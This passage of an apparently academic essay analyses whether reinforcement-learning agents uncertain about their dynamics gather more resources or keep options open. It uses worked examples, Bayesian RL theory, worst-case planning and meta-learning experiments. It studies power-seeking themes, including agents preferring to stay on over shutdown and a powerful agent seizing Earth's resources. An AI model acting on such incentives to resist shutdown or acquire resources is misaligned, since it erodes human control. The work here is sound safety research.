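An agent that does not know its dynamics may face both kinds of risk. It may not know how much it will earn or need later, and it may not know whether the resources it stores will last or work when needed.

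### Agents with linear reward

Many agents in the planning literature have no reason to save in this way. An agent that maximises expected total reward and gets the same reward from every unit it spends has constant marginal utility. Its prudence is zero, so a risk that leaves its average income unchanged does not affect how much it stores.

The value of a stock of resources can still curve if the dynamics limit what the agent can do with it. Carroll and Kimball (2001), in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*, show that a limit on borrowing leads even people with quadratic utility to save as a precaution. Someone who can't borrow has to absorb a shock all at once instead of spreading it over several periods, and saving a little more makes them less likely to reach the limit. This motive appears at levels of wealth where they might or might not reach the limit.

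The risk of being shut down for lack of funds can also lead an agent to gather more resources. Suppose an agent holds 3 units, each worth 1 if spent now. A bill of either 0 or 2 is coming, with equal probability. If the agent cannot pay, it loses a future worth *V*. Any units it holds back and does not need for the bill become worthless.

Holding back 2 units is worth 1 + *V*, since the agent is then sure to survive. Holding back none is worth 3 + *V*/2. Holding back 1 is never best, because it is too little for the bill of 2 and unnecessary otherwise. The agent therefore keeps a reserve if *V* is more than 4. If *V* is more than 2, an informed agent holds back 2 units only when the bill is 2, so it keeps 1 on average. When *V* is 10, uncertainty doubles the average reserve from 1 to 2. When *V* is 3, uncertainty lowers it from 1 to 0, because the uncertain agent prefers to spend everything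 now and risk not surviving.

People who save as a precaution do not always save more when they face more risk. Carroll and Kimball find that a further constraint or risk can weaken the motive to save by hiding the effect of an earlier one. They describe retired people who cannot borrow against their pensions and might eventually have to pay for a nursing home. These people may save so much for that expense that the limit on borrowing no longer affects them.

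### A task with an unknown requirement

In the last example, the agent could not learn anything before the bill arrived. A task that needs an unknown amount of some resource shows what changes when the agent can learn. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 and needs 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, all equally likely. The requirement is a fixed feature of the environment, each unit the agent gathers subtracts *c* from its total reward, and leftover units are worthless. There is no discounting.

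At *c* = 0.15, even 5 units cost only 0.75, so the informed agent always buys exactly what it needs, which is 3 units on average. An agent that does not know the requirement and must buy in advance completes the task with probability *k*/5 if it buys *k* units. Its expected value is *k*/5 − 0.15*k* = 0.05*k*, which is highest at *k* = 5, so it always buys the maximum, 2 units more than the informed agent buys on average.

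At *c* = 0.24, the informed agent still completes the task if it needs at most 4 units, which cost 0.96, but gives up if it needs 5, which would cost 1.20. It therefore gathers (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 0)/5 = 2 units on average, and its value is (0.76 + 0.52 + 0.28 + 0.04 + 0)/5 = 0.32. For the agent that stocks up in advance, each additional unit raises the chance of success by 0.2 but costs 0.24, so it gathers nothing and its value is 0.

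Now suppose that the agent can buy one unit, try the task, and buy another if it fails, without losing the units it already has. Let *W_k* be the value of continuing after *k* units have proved too few. After four failures the requirement must be 5, so one more unit is sure to succeed. Working backwards from there:

- *W*₄ = −0.24 + 1 = 0.76
- *W*₃ = −0.24 + 1/2 + (1/2 × 0.76) = 0.64
- *W*₂ = −0.24 + 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.64) = 0.52
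- *W*₁ = −0.24 + 1/4 + (3/4 × 0.52) = 0.40
- *W*₀ = −0.24 + 1/5 + (4/5 × 0.40) = 0.28

Every value is positive, so the agent starts and never gives up. It gathers exactly what the task needs, 3 units on average, and its value is 1 − 3 × 0.24 = 0.28.

The learner gathers more than the informed agent because it completes the task even when the requirement is 5. The informed agent knows from the start that the task is not worth doing in that case. The learner finds out only after buying 4 units, when one more unit costs 0.24 and is certain to bring in 1, so it buys the fifth. It loses 0.20 overall in this environment, which is one of five, and that accounts for the difference of 0.04 between the two agents' values.

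Raising the price to *c* = 0.40 reverses the comparison again. The informed agent buys 1 or 2 units if that is all it needs, and otherwise buys nothing. The learner would expect to spend 1.20 on the task, so it buys nothing.

| Cost per unit | Informed | Stocks up in advance | Adds a unit and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 units, value 0.55 | 5 units, value 0.25 | 3 units, value 0.55 |
| 0.24 | 2 units, value 0.32 | 0 units, value 0 | 3 units, value 0.28 |
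| 0.40 | 0.6 units, value 0.16 | 0 units, value 0 | 0 units, value 0 |

Not knowing the requirement can therefore lead an agent to gather more or less, depending on the price and on whether it can learn between purchases. Retrying also depends on failure being harmless. If a failed attempt ended the task, the agent would have to stock up in advance, even if it could buy more later.

An inspection that revealed the requirement could likewise reduce or increase gathering. At *c* = 0.15, it would be worth 0.30 to the agent that stocks up in advance, which would then gather 3 units on average instead of 5 because it could skip units it didn't need. At *c* = 0.24, the inspection would be worth 0.32 and would make gathering worthwhile, so the agent would gather 2 units on average instead of none. The information has quasi-option value in both cases.

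### Resources that are useful in every environment

One objection is that these examples use a specialised resource. Money and energy help with almost anything, so an agent might want them whatever the dynamics turned out to be, and its uncertainty would not change that.

The claim that an uncertain agent gathers more resources is partly correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis, includes a short proof that giving an agent more policies to choose from cannot lower the best expected value it can achieve. The proof also holds when the expectation is an average over a prior, so it covers agents that do not know the dynamics of their environment. It assumes that the old policies keep their value and remain available with no added penalty, and it allows the gain to be zero. The paper also notes that acquiring resources in practice may take time, change the environment or provoke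 responses that reduce its value.

A resource can be useful in every environment without being worth acquiring in every environment. Suppose a unit of energy is worth 0.1 to the agent in half of the environments it considers possible and 0.5 in the other half, for an average of 0.3.

| Price of the unit | Informed agent | Uncertain agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always buys | Always buys |
| 0.20 | Buys in half of the environments | Always buys |
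| 0.40 | Buys in half of the environments | Never buys |

The unit is useful in every environment in all three rows, but the objection holds only in the first, where the price is below the unit's lowest possible value. If the agent is also unsure of the price, the objection holds only if the unit's lowest possible value exceeds the highest possible price.

Other agents can make acquiring resources less worthwhile. Resources often belong to someone, and valuable ones may be worth defending or stealing. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists resource acquisition among the goals that many agents share, but notes exceptions when others' actions depend on the agent's goals or other properties. Suppose the price is 0.05 and, with probability *r*, a rival responds to the purchase in a way that reduces the agent's payoff by 1. The purchase is then worth 0.3 − 0.05 − *r* on average, so the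 uncertain agent buys only if *r* is below 0.25. An informed agent, which knows whether the rival will respond, buys whenever the rival will not.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful agent to trade with others only as long as trade brings in more than force would. They also think it implausible that the resources of the inhabited part of the Earth would not be worth the effort of taking, given how much energy sunlight and living things provide there. That argument applies to an agent so strong that nobody can make taking those resources difficult. Their model covers other agents only if the agent has general methods for predicting the results of its actions in the regions where those others live. An agent that does not know its dynamics may lack such methods. If it can learn how a rival will respond only by taking something, its first attempt may provoke that response.

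## How much depends on the prior and on the planner

When an agent's first attempt may be its last, it cannot check its beliefs before acting on them. Its choice then depends on its prior, and two priors can make opposite choices Bayes-optimal in the same environment. If the agent can keep learning, evidence may correct a bad prior, but only in some kinds of environment. In addition, real agents can only approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, and some approximations ignore the value of waiting to learn.

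### When experience corrects the prior

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, asked when a Bayes-optimal agent ends up doing as well as an informed one. Let *L*_μ(π) be the shortfall of policy π in environment μ, meaning the informed agent's value there minus the value of π. If π^B is the Bayes-optimal policy and π is any other, then

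$$p(\mu)\,L_\mu(\pi^B)\;\le\;\sum_\nu p(\nu)\,L_\nu(\pi^B)\;\le\;\sum_\nu p(\nu)\,L_\nu(\pi)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, and the right-hand one holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall under the prior. Dividing by *p*(μ) gives a bound on the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall in the true environment. If, as the agent's lifetime grows, some policy's shortfall per step shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible, then the Bayes-optimal agent's does too. If the prior gives the true environment a probability of 1 in 100, the bound is 100 times the average shortfall, but it still shrinks.

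Ergodic MDPs meet this condition. In an ergodic MDP, some policy visits every state infinitely often, so the agent can always recover from a mistake. Hutter's proof uses a crude policy that acts at random for about *m*^(2/3) steps of an *m*-step lifetime, estimates the dynamics and then follows the best policy for those estimates. If *m* is a million, the random phase lasts 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the lifetime, and the estimates have errors of around 1 per cent, up to constants that depend on the environment.

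This result supports the counting argument for patient agents in reversible environments. Whatever its reward function, the uncertain agent's average reward approaches the informed agent's, so in the long run it must spend most of its time in places about as good as the informed agent's. The condition can also hold when there is an off switch, even though the absorbing state makes the environment non-ergodic. If the agent knows which action shuts it down and can move freely otherwise, it can explore first and shut down later if that turns out to be best.

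But the agent must also become more patient over time. Hutter's theorem for discounted rewards requires the ratio between the weights of successive steps to approach 1, as it does for weights of 1/*k*². The usual discounting by γ^*k* does not meet this requirement.

In the earlier choice between a safe action with a reward of 0.55 and a risky one that succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the agent can permanently give up the better action even though it remains available. Suppose the agent makes this choice forever, with γ = 0.9 and even odds on the two environments. Compared with playing safe, taking the risky action until failures lead successes by one gains about 3.16 in the good environment and loses about 0.54 in the bad one. At even odds this is worth 1.31, so the agent tries it. Once failures lead by one, the probability of the good environment is 0.1, and continuing until they lead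 by two is worth 0.1 × 3.16 − 0.9 × 0.54 = −0.17. The agent therefore plays safe from then on and learns nothing more. In a good environment, this happens with probability 1/9. At γ = 0.99, the agent keeps taking the risky action until failures lead by two, and the probability falls to 1/81.

### Traps and dogmatic priors

When there are traps, which are bad states the agent cannot leave, there may be no policy that does well in every environment. Suppose one of two one-way doors leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a room that gives none. The agent can learn which is which only by going through one. A policy that goes left with probability *q* gets an average reward of *q* in one environment and 1 − *q* in the other, however long it runs. An agent that knows which door is which gets 1 in both, so Hutter's condition fails.

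Traps also make the choice more sensitive to the prior. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.3 per step where it is, for a discounted total of 3. A door leads to a room that gives no reward with probability *p*, and otherwise to one that gives 1 at every step. If the door is one-way, going through is worth 10(1 − *p*), so the agent tries it only if *p* is below 0.7. If the agent can come back after one step, finding a bad room is still worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it tries the door if *p* is below about 0.96. Two agents that put *p* at 0.6 and 0.8 would therefore both try the door if they could come back, but only the first would try a one-way door.

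Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took this to its extreme for AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation, which they call hell. The agent assigns this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture of environments the remaining ε/(1 + ε). On a scale where the best possible value is 1, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent follows π for as long as it expects a value above ε from it. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that deviating leads to hell, and it keeps following a policy that gives a reward of 0.02 per step even if a far better one is available.

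Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Observations cannot correct it, because both parts of the mixture predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. A bad prior does less harm to a system that only predicts, because it sees the next observation whatever it predicted, while an agent sees the results only of the actions it takes. With Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI extends, a different universal prior changes the number of errors on a computable deterministic sequence only by a constant.

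A dogmatic prior can make an agent keep its options or give them up, depending on the policy π that the prior makes it follow. If π is to stand still, the agent keeps every option but never uses any. If π is to walk into an absorbing state that yields more than ε, the agent gives up all its other options.

However, AIXI's prior covers rewards as well as dynamics, so hell has low reward by definition. If an agent has known rewards over physical states, its prior can only make it expect that deviating leads to a particular place, which it may like. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that staying on leads to one fixed place, and otherwise expects a free choice among a thousand places. With independent uniform rewards, it prefers staying on to shutdown with probability 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.505, compared with 0.999 for an agent certain of the free choice. This dogmatic prior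 removes nearly all of the tendency to stay on but does not reverse it.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is another construction, and it makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. An unknown random string scrambles the agent's actions at every step, so its choices don't affect what it expects to observe. This resembles the earlier case in which a uniform prior over relabellings made an absorbing state worth as much as a thousand rooms.

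Optimality criteria do not rule out such priors. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones. They note that more exploration can reduce the problem. But where there are traps, exploring more also makes an agent more likely to fall into one.

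### Planning for the worst case

An agent that has no good basis for a prior could instead choose the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\in M}\;V^\pi_\mu$$

Here *M* is the set of environments that the agent considers possible, without probabilities. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, combines the two approaches. The agent averages over the uncertainties it can assign probabilities to and assumes the worst about the others.

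The worst-case rule sometimes favours waiting. In the two-door example, going through either door guarantees no reward, and choosing by a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Waiting to learn which door is right guarantees 1 minus the penalty for waiting, so the worst-case planner waits if the penalty is below 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent with a prior of 0.6 on one door waits only if the penalty is below 0.4.

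The opposite can happen when the alternative is shutdown. In the earlier example, the Bayes-optimal agent stayed on, although this could lead to a cellar with a reward of −1 instead of a workshop with a reward of 10. Staying on has a worst case of −1 and shutting down gives 0, so the worst-case planner shuts down immediately. Unlike waiting at the doors, which helps whichever door is right, staying on helps only if the room is the workshop. A worst-case planner gives no weight to an option's value in some environments if keeping the option is a net loss in another.

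Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their test with traps uses two slot-machine arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. In a safe world, it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm pays more often but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a policy that knows the world.

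| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. On that reading, the arm that gives a reward more often is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm this is, and gives the risky world a probability of *r*, expects 0.7 − 10*r* from it and 0.3 from the other. It therefore avoids the first arm if *r* is above 0.04. The Bayesian agent does badly in the third row because its prior probability of a risky world is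 below 0.04, and it can discover the danger only by triggering a catastrophe.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this failure without a probability for the risky world. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, because it nearly always pulls the worse arm. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior matches it in risky worlds and does much better in safe ones. Worst-case planning is therefore most attractive when nobody can estimate even roughly how likely a trap is.

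The worst-case planner's choice still depends on which environments are in *M*. If *M* includes one in which any deviation from π leads to hell, the planner will not deviate as long as π guarantees more than 0. It doesn't weight environments by probability, so this holds even if the environment has a one-in-a-million chance of being the true one, which a Bayesian agent would ignore. If *M* includes a hell for every policy, all policies have the same worst case and the rule ranks them equally.

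The agent's choice also depends on how the worst case is defined. Aryal and colleagues' agent maximises its worst-case reward, but they evaluate it by regret. In the workshop example, the greatest possible regret is 10 for shutting down and 1 for staying on until the agent sees the room. An agent choosing between these two plans to minimise its greatest regret would therefore stay on.

### Planning by sampling environments

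Even with a good prior, an agent usually has to approximate the exact calculation. In 2012 Guez and colleagues published Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), which builds a search tree only where the search seems useful. Before each real action, it repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw one complete transition rule at random from the agent's current belief.
2. Simulate a future under that rule, starting from the present hyperstate. At each point already in the tree, choose the action with the highest average return so far, plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
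3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and continue with a simple policy to get a rough estimate of the remaining return.
4. Update the average return of every action taken in the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average return. Guez and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations, the estimated values come within any chosen margin of the Bayes-optimal ones.

BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, but the simulations still produce the right beliefs. In the two-step example, suppose 1,000 simulations begin with the risky action. About 500 use the good environment, and 450 of these succeed. The other 500 use the bad environment, and 50 of these succeed. Of the 500 simulations in which the risky action succeeds, 450 use the good environment. That fraction, 0.9, is the posterior probability of the good environment after a success.

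The algorithm also saves time by sampling only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. Guez and colleagues compared the total rewards of several algorithms on four standard problems, with up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step. These included Asmuth and Littman's tree search BFS3, SBOSS, which combines several sampled environments optimistically, and BEB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions.

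| Problem | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze, 264 states | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

BAMCP's lead was small on the easiest problem and large on the two hardest. A further test used an infinite grid where rewards depended on hidden properties of the rows and columns. Giving BAMCP a prior with the row and column parameters swapped reduced its reward, and better planning did not make up for the wrong prior.

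The convergence proof does not limit how long the search may take. Guez and colleagues note that environments can mislead the search for a long time when the best policy lies in a region where rewards are generally low. A planner that uses this search may therefore undervalue a rare option reached through unpromising first steps, like the two rare actions in Turner and colleagues' example.

Posterior sampling needs less computation. The agent draws one environment from its belief and acts as if that environment were the true one until it draws again. BAMCP also draws single environments, but it averages over many simulations before acting. Even with accurate beliefs, a posterior sampler places no value on waiting to learn, because it plans as if it already knew the environment. At the two doors, it never waits. It goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, matching its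 belief about where the reward is, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always going left would earn 0.6, and waiting would earn 0.9. In the workshop example, the posterior sampler shuts down immediately with probability 0.6, while the Bayes-optimal agent never does.

### Agents trained on many environments

An agent can learn Bayes-adaptive behaviour through training instead of planning at each step. In memory-based meta-learning, a neural network with a memory acts in many environments drawn from a fixed distribution, and training adjusts the network to raise its average return. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains why this should produce a near-Bayes-optimal policy. The training distribution takes the place of the prior, because the average over sampled environments approximates the average over a prior, and the network can do well only by using its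 observations of the current environment.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, where the exact solution is known. They trained ten networks for each task, with episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions and rewards were nearly indistinguishable from those of the exact solution. Mikulik and colleagues also fitted maps between the networks' internal states and the statistics that a Bayesian agent would track, such as the number of successes and failures for each arm. These maps were accurate, but on many tasks they were about as accurate for untrained networks, so the similarity in behaviour is stronger evidence than the similarity in internal states.

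Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) introduced VariBAD, which trains one network to infer which environment the agent is in and another to act on that uncertain inference. They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, returning the agent to its starting point after each 15-step episode. The exact Bayes-optimal policy searched the possible cells in order and, from the second episode, matched an agent that knew the goal's location. VariBAD matched that agent from the third episode, while posterior sampling needed six. In four simulated walking and running tasks, VariBAD performed nearly as well within a single episode as an agent that had been told the task.

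In the grid and three of the movement tasks, the agent isn't told which goal, direction or speed to aim for, so the uncertainty is about rewards. Only the fourth movement task varies the physical system and therefore the dynamics. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that if the environments differ from those in training, the agent's inferences will be wrong, and its policy may not work well even with corrected inferences. This is another case of a bad prior, caused here by the choice of training environments.

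*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Bayes-adaptive approach to language models that reason step by step. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a model for memorising the answers to its training problems. The paper's method, BARL, has the model write five solutions to each problem and treats each proposed answer as a hypothesis about which answer will earn the reward. During training, it gives less weight to hypotheses whose predicted rewards do not match the observed ones, which encourages the model to abandon a failing approach and try another.

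They first tried the idea on a toy task in which a small network had to produce the same symbol three times in a row. The correct symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. A network with ordinary training memorised the two training answers and did poorly in the test, while one trained with BARL learned to try new triplets when earlier ones failed. They then trained three language models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over four benchmarks. GRPO is a standard method that rewards correct final answers, and the progress method also rewards steps that make the correct answer more likely.

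| Model | Before training | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

BARL leads the better of the other two methods by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, a small margin given standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points over three training runs. Efficiency improved more, and in tests with the smallest model BARL used up to 50 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than GRPO and up to 39 per cent fewer than the progress method.

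In these experiments, the model is uncertain about which answer earns the reward, since the dynamics only add the next piece of text to what it has already written. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because the model can disregard a wrong turn and lose only some tokens. The same is true of the hidden-goal grid, and a bandit has the same arms available after every pull, even in Aryal and colleagues' test with traps. None of these experiments measures whether an agent that is unsure of its dynamics keeps more options open, or gathers more resources, than one that knows them and has the same rewards.

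Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied agents that face irreversible states without knowing in advance which states these are, such as a robot arm that can push an object off a table and out of reach. Their system, PAINT, learns to recognise these states, avoid them and ask a person for help when it is stuck. A person has to label only some states as reversible or irreversible, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible until someone intervenes. A binary search can therefore find the first irreversible state in 1,000 steps with about ten labels. On difficult object-handling tasks, PAINT needed around 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

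However, PAINT's agents avoid irreversible states because Xie and colleagues assign those states a lower reward than any other. The agents would avoid those states even if they knew the dynamics perfectly, so their caution is not evidence that uncertainty gives agents a reason to keep their options open.
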